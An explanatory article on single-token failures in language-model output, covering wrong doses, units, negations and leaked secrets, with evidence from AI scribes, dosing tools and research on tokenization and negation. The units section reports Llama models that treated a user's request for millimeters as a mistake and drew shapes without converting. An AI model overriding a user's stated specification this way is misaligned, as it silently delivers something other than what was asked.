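# Single-token failures: when one wrong word makes a good answer dangerous

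## What is a single-token failure?

A single-token failure is an error in one word, number or symbol that makes an otherwise good answer from a language model harmful. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in small units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. Most wrong tokens do little damage. Readers can still understand a sentence with a misspelt adjective, for example. An error is dangerous when it falls on a critical token, one on which the safety of the whole answer depends, such as the digit in a dose or the word "not" in a warning.

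Suppose a nurse asks a model how to give morphine to a nine-month-old baby after an operation. The model's 400-word answer correctly explains how to prepare the injection, how slowly to give it, which signs of failing breathing to look for and when to call a doctor. But it gives the dose as "5 mg", ten times the correct 0.5 mg for this baby. In a word-by-word comparison with a correct version, 399 of the 400 words match, an overlap of 99.75%. Writing "promptly" instead of "quickly" would lower the overlap by the same amount.

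ABC News reported in *Study Finds Medication Errors Common* (2001) that a doctor at Children's Hospital in Washington prescribed 0.5 mg of morphine for a nine-month-old girl recovering from an operation. She received 5 mg, went into cardiac arrest and died. According to *Medication errors* (2001), an article for clinicians, the doctor wrote ".5 mg" without a leading zero, and a unit secretary reportedly missed the decimal point and copied the order into the medication record as "5 mg". The nurse gave that dose without questioning it and gave it again two hours later. No language model was involved, but the error was of the same kind, because the rest of the order was correct and "5 mg" does not look like a mistake.

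### Types of wrong token

Doses are the easiest case to picture, but the same thing can happen wherever a small piece of text carries a lot of weight.

| What goes wrong | Correct text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Digit or decimal point | Give 0.5 mg | Give 5 mg |
| Unit | Give 50 mcg | Give 50 mg |
| Negation | Isotretinoin is not safe in pregnancy | Isotretinoin is safe in pregnancy |
| Look-alike name | Morphine 10 mg | Hydromorphone 10 mg |
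| Identifier or code | Wipe disk 2 | Wipe disk 3 |
| Comparison operator | Withhold if pulse < 60 | Withhold if pulse > 60 |
| Disclosed secret | Log in with your own password | Log in with Tulip4471 |

Hospital staff have long confused several of these pairs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024), compiled from US medication error reports, includes ".5 mg" read as 5 mg, "µg" (micrograms) read as "mg", a thousandfold difference, and the signs > and < mistaken for each other. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a fatal case involving look-alike drug names. A doctor ordered 10 mg of morphine for an emergency patient, but staff took hydromorphone from the drawer by mistake. The dose was equivalent to some 60 or 70 mg of morphine, and the patient died after leaving the hospital. These cases show how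 little text can separate a safe instruction from a lethal one, but they involve people misreading text and mishandling drugs, so they are not evidence that models write the same errors.

Models have trouble with negation when reading as well as when writing. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested models on finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. The models sometimes took phrases beginning "no evidence of" to mean the opposite.

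Unlike the other failures in the table, the disclosed secret may be accurate. The password does harm because it should not be in the answer at all, so a fact check would not catch it.

### How single is "single"?

"Single-token" is a loose term, because one word or number may be several tokens to the model. Each model has a tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and tokenizers differ. A long word such as "unbelievable" may be split into "un", "believ" and "able". *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports that the number 578 is one token in Llama 3 but three in Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, one per digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts one token for the number 100 in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, whose tokenizers add a token for the leading space.

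Identifiers split less predictably. One scheme in *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect model behaviour, splits "username12345" into "username", "1", "23" and "45". Some tokenizers also split off the end of a contraction, so only the fragment "'t" makes "can't" negative.

Even the morphine example is a single-token failure only in a loose sense. If a tokenizer separates digits, "0.5" is three tokens and "5" is one. But the model made only one error, writing "5" where "0" should have come, and then wrote "mg" as it would have anyway. A single-token failure is therefore best defined as any error confined to one word, number or symbol, however many tokens that item takes up.

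Finding the bad token afterwards is usually possible, if there is one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), several language models each identified the "error token" in failed answers. Their instructions used the example of "Lyon" wrongly given as the capital of France. The models agreed far more often than chance, and human annotators approved a high share of the choices they checked. But the annotators checked only cases where most of the models already agreed, and they accepted choices up to three tokens off in either direction, which is about as precise as the term "error token" can be.

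### What falls outside

A rough test for a single-token failure is whether the rest of the answer can stay the same once the one wrong item is corrected, as it can in the morphine answer.

An omission fails this test because there is no wrong token to correct. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in language models' medical answers into 13 kinds, and it separates omissions from two kinds that closely fit this subject. In a dosage error, the treatment is right but the dose, frequency or timing is wrong. In a threshold error, the action is right but the cut-off is wrong, such as a blood-pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. The paper illustrates omission with advice on sertraline, an antidepressant: do not stop it abruptly, and taper the dose with your doctor. Leaving out the sentence about tapering takes a new sentence to repair, but leaving out only the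 "not" is a single-token failure because restoring that word repairs the advice.

Answers with a wrong judgment at the bottom fail the test for a different reason. Among the examples in the same taxonomy is a patient with stomach pain who gets a likely diagnosis of diabetes. Only one word is wrong there, but if the answer goes on to recommend a diet and blood tests for diabetes, then changing that word leaves the rest still wrong. (An early slip that derails a chain of reasoning, such as a bad sum in the second line of a calculation, is a reasoning error on the same grounds.)

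Wrong judgments may well be a larger problem in practice than single-token failures. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined a system that reviewed patients' medicines for British general practice, and counted 178 failures across 148 patients. Of these, 25 were factual errors and 153 were failures to reason about the situation: the system acted too soon out of overconfidence (51), did not adjust a standard protocol to the patient (49), misunderstood how health care works in practice (30) or proposed steps in an unsafe order (23). Changing one word would seldom fix a reasoning failure, and some of the factual errors may also have involved more than one word, so single-token failures were probably a small part of the failures in that study. The reason to study them separately is how much harm each one can do and how easily a reader can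 miss it.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model generates text from left to right. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (University of New Mexico, teaching series on language models). It adds the token to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

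Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities, as Real Python, a site for programmers, explains. If token *i* has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "0" a probability of 98% at the start of the baby's dose, and "5" the remaining 2%. One answer in 50 will have the overdose. At temperature 2 the share rises to one in 8, and at temperature 0.5 it falls to about one in 2,400. At temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest score, which removes the overdose in this example. But if "5" had been the most probable token, a low temperature would have made the error close to certain.

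Users are also becoming less able to use temperature as a remedy. Real Python notes that a setting of 0 still does not make results fully repeatable, and that Anthropic's API rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

### How people and programs compare answers

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to continue text. They then train it further on examples of good answers, tasks with results that a program can check, and judgments of which of two answers is better. Training on these judgments is called preference training, and its data consists of preference pairs.

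According to Lambert, a company collects a preference by showing a rater a prompt with two answers and asking which is better. The rater often marks a scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight points with no tie. Before training, developers usually reduce the mark to a label that records only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected". A rater who finds the 0.5 mg answer vastly better than the 5 mg answer therefore produces the same label as a rater who slightly prefers a tidy paragraph to a clumsy one. In many popular public datasets, the rater is now a language model.

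A reward model turns such pairs into a general-purpose scorer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which gives a single number for a whole answer, and training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

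$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores 1 point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Developers then have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

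Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate scorer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs, so that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The method is simpler to run, and many publicly released models have used it. Lambert points out that its basic form gives every pair equal weight. Like training with a reward model, DPO works at the level of whole answers.

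After training, developers want to know whether the model has improved. For open-ended questions, they often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats. The judge may score one answer, for example from 1 to 10, pick the better of two, or rate an answer against a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts. The instructions usually name several qualities to assess. A widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces lists accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

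A win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats another's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate it. A judge compares the model under test with a fixed opponent on every prompt and gives one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. Any win counts 1, a tie counts 0.5 and any loss counts 0, so a disastrous loss lowers the score no more than a narrow one. The win rate is the average over all prompts. Two standard test sets have 750 and 805 prompts. A model with 420 wins, 60 ties and 270 losses on the smaller set has a win rate of (420 + 30) / 750, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that raw verdicts from LLM judges can rank models differently from human preferences.

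The two morphine answers, one with "0.5 mg" and one with "5 mg", are a minimal pair, meaning they are identical except for one or a few tokens. Such a pair raises three questions. The first is whether the rater, the reward model or the judge detects the error. The second is how heavily a detected error is weighed against a warmer tone or a clearer layout in some other comparison, and whether a tenfold overdose counts for more than a typing error. The third is whether training that makes the bad answer less likely penalizes only the "5" or also the several hundred harmless tokens around it. A fix for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A judge that catches every wrong dose still has little influence if the penalty for a wrong dose is no larger than the penalty for a dull paragraph, and a severe penalty teaches the model little if it falls mostly on the correct instructions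 about breathing.

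## Where have one-word errors done harm, and how common are they?

Documented one-word errors by AI systems come mostly from medicine, with a few from software. The errors are better documented than the harm. The largest known loss among these cases is $1.78 million, at a cryptocurrency lender whose code contained a wrong price, though it is unclear how much AI was to blame. A patient in England received a false diagnosis because an AI tool dropped one word. The larger medical studies counted errors or rated how dangerous they could have been, but did not follow patients to see whether anyone was harmed.

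### Medical notes

Most of the evidence is about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A scribe is easier to check than a chatbot because its note can be compared with a recording or the doctor's memory of the consultation.

In the clearest case of a lost negation, an AI scribe in England's National Health Service (NHS) dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result. The result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and similar conditions, but the patient heard that they had demyelination. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* recounts the case from a 2026 warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. In another case, a scribe recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed. Both are single-token failures because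 correcting one word would fix the note.

Two more of the watchdog's cases fall outside the definition because correcting the notes means adding or deleting a whole instruction. One scribe left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

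Healthwatch collected individual cases, which can't be used to work out how common the errors are. The NHS in England uses 27 scribes. Patients are often the ones who notice the mistakes, so errors that no patient noticed are probably missing from the collection. The demyelination patient received a false diagnosis of a serious condition, which is itself a harm, but The Next Web does not report that anyone took the wrong drug or had the wrong treatment because of these errors.

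The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 AI scribes the province had approved for its doctors recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

The share of notes that named a wrong drug may be lower than 60%. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. If each scribe wrote one note per recording, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes named a wrong drug. Since every vendor used the same recordings, one hard-to-hear drug name could explain most of the failures. The auditor does not name the drugs or give an example of a wrong dose. No real patients took part, so nobody was harmed.

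The test may also have made the scribes look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes before submitting them.

Even here, omissions were more common than wrong drugs. Seventeen of the 20 scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Nine included made-up information, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

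All 20 vendors won approval even though the evaluators noticed the wrong drugs, because accuracy counted for very little in the scoring. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points out of 530, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could get zero and still reach the 371 points needed to pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight. Supply Ontario disagreed, though it agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases.

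Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, responded that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines in Ontario tell doctors to review the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the AI scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had.

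The auditor contrasted this with England, where NHS guidance from April 2025 told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But The Next Web reports that the British regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices, and that guidance published in August leaves out tools that only transcribe speech. A scribe that drops "null" may therefore never undergo the safety tests required of medical devices.

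### How often are the errors serious?

The best figures on severity come from the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 of these drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, with 4 and 5 meaning a serious or imminent risk. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues report that 337 of the 356 notes (94.7%) were free of significant errors, meaning only that they had no error rated 4 or 5. Of the 356, 242 had no problems at all.

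The other 19 notes (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. If that share held for the whole pilot, the scribe wrote about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error in two months, give or take a couple of hundred because the sample was small. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and were judging notes of their own visits, which could have made the figure too high or too low.

The examples in the study include several errors that could come down to a word or a number:

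| Error in the draft note | Severity |
|---|---|
| An electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) called an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) | 2 |
| An anxiety drug listed for the patient instead of the patient's spouse | 2 |
| "Increase dose if symptoms improve", contrary to the treatment plan | 3 |
| A wrong dose in the treatment plan | 4 |
| A wrong statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug | 5 |

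Swapping two similar names for heart tests got a fairly mild rating, while a wrong dose came near the top of the scale, so the number of wrong words is a poor guide to how dangerous an error is. Taylor and colleagues did not count one-word errors separately. Their survey had four categories: information from the visit that the scribe recorded wrongly, omissions, inventions and bias. A wrong dose could be either wrongly recorded information or an invention. Based on the 19 notes, at most 5.3% of the assessed notes contained a one-word error that the doctor both noticed and rated as serious.

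Omissions were the most common error in this study too, affecting 64 notes, while inventions affected 41 and wrongly recorded information affected 33. But the inventions were more often serious. The doctors gave a rating of 4 or 5 to nine of the 41 inventions (22%) and seven of the 64 omissions (11%). The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat wrong text as a minor problem just because missing text is more common.

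### Do doctors correct the notes?

The Davis pilot also gives some idea of how much doctors edit a scribe's notes. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing figures, 143 (14.9%) went into the record unedited. Doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Many of the 143 unedited notes were probably fine, since two thirds of the assessed drafts had nothing wrong with them. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the 143 contained errors, so the lack of edits doesn't prove that doctors failed to check.

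The editing figure counts words, which makes it a poor measure of whether doctors catch single-token failures. A doctor who corrects only a tenfold overdose has made a vital change but adds almost nothing to the figure. Another might rewrite 9% of the note for style and leave the overdose in place. To find out whether review works, researchers would have to compare the serious errors in the drafts with those left in the final notes. The study did not do this, although it concluded that careful review remains essential.

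A smaller experiment suggests why some errors survive review. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real consultations into scripts. Medical residents playing the doctor and researchers playing the patient read them aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents then found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes. Of these, 88 were omissions, 19 were irrelevant or misplaced text, and 10 were additions. Only 10 were "wrong outputs", where the scribe recorded something incorrect, such as linking contrast dye to the wrong test.

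Some of the 88 omissions were probably single-token failures too. One note on an ear examination, for example, left out which ear was examined, and adding "left" or "right" may have been enough to fix it. The study did not rate the severity of errors, and no patients were at risk. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's, so neither figure is a good guide to scribes in general. Both this test and the Davis pilot used products available in 2024, and current ones may well do better.

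Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for doctors to catch, because a doctor must remember something that is not on the page, perhaps after seeing several more patients, whereas a wrong statement is there to be read. This is reasonable for an invented diagnosis, which a doctor would probably recognize as strange, but less convincing for doses. A doctor who reads "50 mg" has to remember having said "15 mg", because nothing about "50 mg" looks wrong if both are normal doses of the drug. Catching that error takes about as much memory as catching an omission.

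Omissions still seem to be the larger problem in medicine overall, and they account for most of the severe errors in NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice from language models.

### Answers about doses

A doctor who asks an AI tool for a dose may not already know it, and is then less likely to notice a wrong one than a doctor reviewing a scribe's note, who has heard the correct dose.

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool whose maker says that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found mistakes in its dosing advice for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) adds that the tool also answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest*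 (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin library group, explains that the researchers wrote the questions themselves to test the tool. The errors therefore did not reach a patient.

The study shows that a widely used tool can give a dangerous dose, but not how often doctors get one, because its test questions are not a sample of what doctors ask. A dose may also be too high because the tool did not account for something like the patient's weak kidneys, which would not be a one-word error.

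Doximity's dose test deserves more caution because it is a vendor's study of its rivals. Doximity, best known as a professional network for doctors, also sells them an AI assistant that competes with OpenEvidence (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, the company released research in which its own dose-verification tool outperformed general-purpose AI models. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, called the release Doximity's latest attempt to stand out as the big AI companies move into health care.

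Doximity has a considerable commercial stake in the result. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reports that the number of health systems that have bought the company's AI products rose from 165 to more than 190 in a quarter, and describes the launch of its DoseCheck tool as part of an effort to compete on clinical reliability. The result could still be correct, and it would be surprising if general-purpose models never got a dose wrong. But a company that designs such a test can easily choose questions that favor its own product, even unintentionally. The result is a reason for someone else to run the test, and until then it is weak evidence of how often the rival models fail.

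One way to measure how common these errors are is to test models independently on a single drug. *Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint, examined whether leading language models can follow basic dosing rules for replacing potassium in a series of clinical cases. Hospitals give potassium routinely, but even a small dosing error can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. An existing benchmark, MedAgentBench, included potassium dosing but tested only one rule, which the preprint describes as too simple for the real task. A test like this can produce an error rate per dose, though for written cases and not for patients.

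### Code

The largest loss came from a program that priced an asset in the wrong currency. Moonwell lends cryptocurrency to people who deposit other cryptocurrency as security. In February 2026, its code began valuing one accepted token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200.

The code had the right number in the wrong unit. One token was worth about 1.12 ether (ETH), another cryptocurrency, and the code treated this as a price in dollars. It should have multiplied the number by the dollar price of ether, which was about $1,960 judging by the two prices:

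$$1.12 \times \$1{,}960 \approx \$2{,}200$$

Lending services like Moonwell let outsiders pay off a loan and take the deposit once the deposit seems too small to cover the debt. At $1.12 per token, the deposits behind sound loans appeared almost worthless. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in bad debt, meaning loans that the remaining deposits could not cover.

Moonwell only partly fits the definition of a single-token failure. The result looks exactly like a wrong unit, but the code was missing a multiplication, so fixing it meant adding a step to the calculation, not just changing a word. The role of AI is also uncertain. A security auditor who blamed AI-written code for the loss later softened the criticism. The case is good evidence that a very small coding mistake can be expensive, but much weaker evidence that language models make such mistakes more often than programmers do.

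### Leaked secrets

When a model leaks a secret, the problem usually starts before the model writes anything. A 2026 study checked 17,022 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that teach an AI agent a new task, such as posting to a website, for leaked credentials such as passwords and access keys. The main cause of leaks was ordinary debugging output. Programmers often have a program print its internal values while they test it. If one of those values is a password, the printed text goes to the model, which can then repeat the password in an answer. Other leaks came from keys that developers had typed directly into a skill's files, and some malicious skills stole credentials.

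So a secret can leak even when the model chooses its words correctly, and the most direct remedy is to keep secrets out of the text it receives. The study counted skills that contain a leak rather than answers in which a model gave a secret away, and a skill can have such a flaw for months without anyone exploiting it.

The Auditor General of Ontario also describes a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. A former staff member had used an unapproved AI transcription tool, which recorded a meeting where staff discussed patients and then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees. This did harm, because people received information they should not have had. But the notes may have been accurate, and changing a word in them would not have prevented the breach.

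### Why there is still no rate

None of these sources gives the share of answers that contain a single-token failure, so they can't establish how common such failures are. Ontario's auditor counted vendors, the Davis doctors counted notes with an error of any length, and Healthwatch collected cases. Nobody recorded the information needed to convert one kind of count into another.

Researchers could measure the rate with existing methods. They would take a random sample of real answers, have experts mark every harmful error, and record whether changing one word or number fixes the answer. But the sample would have to be large. If reviewers found no such errors in 356 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 120, by the usual 95% standard. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to review about 3,000 notes and find no such errors. Even at a rate of one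 in 1,000, a scribe would have produced seven or eight bad notes in the Davis pilot.

The scribe studies also lack a comparison with people, who make such slips too, as in the fatal morphine overdose. None of the studies had doctors write their own notes of the same visits and then counted the errors in the same way. If 5.3% of a scribe's drafts contain a serious error, that rate could be higher or lower than that of a doctor typing at the end of a long day. Biro's scripts would make the comparison fairly easy, because residents could write up the same 11 conversations by hand, and reviewers could mark both sets of notes without knowing which were which.

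## Why do models write the wrong digit, unit or negation?

Some wrong tokens are chosen by chance during sampling, but the model gave others a probability of 99% or more. The probabilities go wrong for different reasons in numbers, negations and units. The evidence comes mostly from school mathematics, quiz questions and code, and little from medicine.

### Numbers

Some models write several digits as one token, as Llama 3 does with 578. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 takes digits in threes, starting from the left. The first token of a long number therefore doesn't settle how large the number is:

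| Number | Tokens in Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|
| 150 | 150 |
| 1500 | 150, 0 |
| 15000 | 150, 00 |

After a model writes "150" in a dose, the next token could be a unit or another zero, and an extra zero would make the dose ten times too high. Tokenizers that separate digits have the same weakness, since 5, 50 and 500 differ only in how many zeros follow the 5.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested whether it matters how digits are grouped into tokens. Adding commas to numbers made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right instead of the left, and the models then did much better at arithmetic. Without the commas, their errors followed regular patterns. Digit grouping could plausibly cause wrong doses too, but this evidence is indirect because the study tested old models on arithmetic, not on recalling doses.

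Training adds another problem. While a model learns to continue text, a formula called cross-entropy loss measures how bad each prediction of the next token was. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

Suppose the correct dose is 50 mg and the tokenizer has a single token for 50. Two models each give 50 a probability of 90%, but one puts the remaining 10% on 49 and the other puts it on 500. Both have a loss of 0.105, although the second model would write a tenfold overdose one time in ten. The training update lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to its probability, regardless of what number it stands for.

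*Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a nominal scale, where numbers are only labels, like the names of cities. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025), a paper on scoring image quality, describes how, when a number takes several tokens, the loss can even be smaller for a prediction that is further from the true score. If the correct number is 50, for example, 49 has two wrong digits and 90 has only one.

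It's unclear how much of the trouble with numbers comes from the training loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match its training text, so a model that has seen a dose many times should learn it anyway. The problem is probably worse for rare doses. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the loss matters. Adding a penalty that grows with numerical distance helped models of up to 11 billion parameters get more numbers exactly right. But numerical distance is a poor measure of harm, because wiping disk 3 instead of disk 2 is a disaster even though the numbers differ by only one.

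### Negation

Models often give the same answer to a question and to its negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any other city is a good answer to the second. The researchers built 105,048 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks, and used half of them for this test. They counted only cases where a model had answered the original question correctly.

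The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. Repetition was more common when a model was more confident in its original answer, which is surprising because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to rule out.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negation through the inner workings of four open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3-12B. They found that "not" shifts the model's internal state at the end of the question in nearly the same direction, whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift does three things:

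- It weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid". Attention heads are parts of the model that carry information from earlier words to later ones.
- It strengthens other heads that favor the right kind of answer, here a city.
- It activates neurons that favor a particular replacement, such as "Paris".

The model lowers the score of the right answer, "Madrid", and raises the score of "Paris", but "Madrid" still has the higher score if it started far enough ahead. The model doesn't use its knowledge of the right answer to rule that answer out. In one attention head, the share of attention on words that point to the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the model switched answers, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. Repetition is also more likely when the replacement the model ranks highest happens to be the original answer.

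Yoon and colleagues then took the cases where the model had repeated itself and doubled the change in the relevant neurons. The model gave a different answer in 41% of these cases. This is good evidence that weak suppression causes many of the failures, although the model still repeated itself in most cases.

Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), requires stronger suppression when the original answer is more confident. It takes the scores that the model gives to each possible first token of the answer, with and without the negation, and exaggerates the difference between them:

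$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. The negation moves both scores in the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. Multiplying these changes by β = 1.8 gives "Madrid" 6.4 and "Paris" 9.4. The method uses the smallest β that puts another token ahead by a set fraction of the original lead (here, half of 6), then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

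Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on one of the six benchmarks and compared ALiT with other methods, including DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. These are the results on unseen questions from that benchmark:

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 99.7% | 91% |
| ALiT | 97% | 99.9% | 87% |
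| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 100% | 8% |
| DPO | 100% | 43% | 74% |

DPO taught the model to avoid "Madrid", but the new answer was often not a city. Supervised fine-tuning taught it a few stock replacements. ALiT avoided both problems and carried over fairly well to the other five benchmarks, where the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%. The model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. ALiT helped much less when the original answer was also the model's most common replacement, raising the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%. Yoon and colleagues tested the training only on this model.

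These questions test how a model reads "not", whereas the isotretinoin error is a failure to write it. The 37–71% range therefore doesn't show how often models drop "not" from a warning, which probably happens far less often. People do ask negated questions that are less odd than "What is not the capital of Spain?", such as which painkiller isn't safe in late pregnancy. A model that replies "paracetamol", the right answer to the opposite question, steers the patient away from a safe drug with one wrong word.

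### Units

Unit errors often come from an unstated assumption. In *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications*, Wen and Zhang (2025) asked five models from 2024 to write code that draws shapes for computer chips. Wen and Zhang gave many sizes in millimeters, but the drawing software reads a number without a unit as micrometers, so a model had to account for the default unit and convert. Wrong scale was one of the most noticeable problems, along with code that crashed.

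The models also tended to make different wrong assumptions. For a circle with a radius of 10 mm, each assumption would have this effect:

| Assumed default unit | Number in the code | Radius drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Micrometers (correct) | 10,000 | 10 mm |
| Millimeters (Llama models) | 10 | 10 micrometers, a thousand times too small |
| Nanometers (Claude, sometimes) | 10,000,000 | 10 meters, a thousand times too large |
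| Meters (GPT-4o, occasionally) | 0.01 | 10 nanometers, a million times too small |

Some scaling errors happened because models ignored the request for millimeters, not because they made a wrong assumption. Llama models sometimes recalled the correct default unit but treated the user's request as a mistake. They drew the shape without converting and added a comment such as "not mm, as the GDSII format is in micrometers" (GDSII is a file format for chip layouts).

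Wen and Zhang chose millimeters to make the task harder, and newer models may well do better. But the difficulty remains in any code where numbers appear without units. A reader who sees "10" has nothing to compare it with, and a circle of the wrong size still looks like a circle. The Moonwell loss happened in the same way. A written dose is safer in this respect because it normally includes its unit.

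### Why the error stays in the answer

A wrong token would do less harm if the model corrected it a line later. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) measured how often models recover. The researchers gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. The steps were correct in one version and contained a wrong sum or a change of unit in another. The test used 100 problems for each type of error.

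One partial solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash was given "40 − 7 = 89", labeled it a typo and worked out the right number.

| Model | Correct after a sound start | Correct after a wrong sum | Correct after a sound start (unit test) | Correct after a unit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 83% | 50% |
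| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | 97% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Average of all 13 | 96% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

Wrong sums lowered scores by 18 percentage points on average, and unit changes lowered them by 8.6. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the smallest models' scores fell too far for chance to explain. Larger models mostly recovered from wrong sums. Size helped less with unit changes, though small models had also lost less from them.

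The unit figure probably overstates the problem. The inserted conversions were mathematically valid, such as 160 minutes to 9,600 seconds. A model that answered "9,600" had the right length of time but was marked wrong. That was fair when the question asked for minutes, but Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many of the questions didn't specify a unit.

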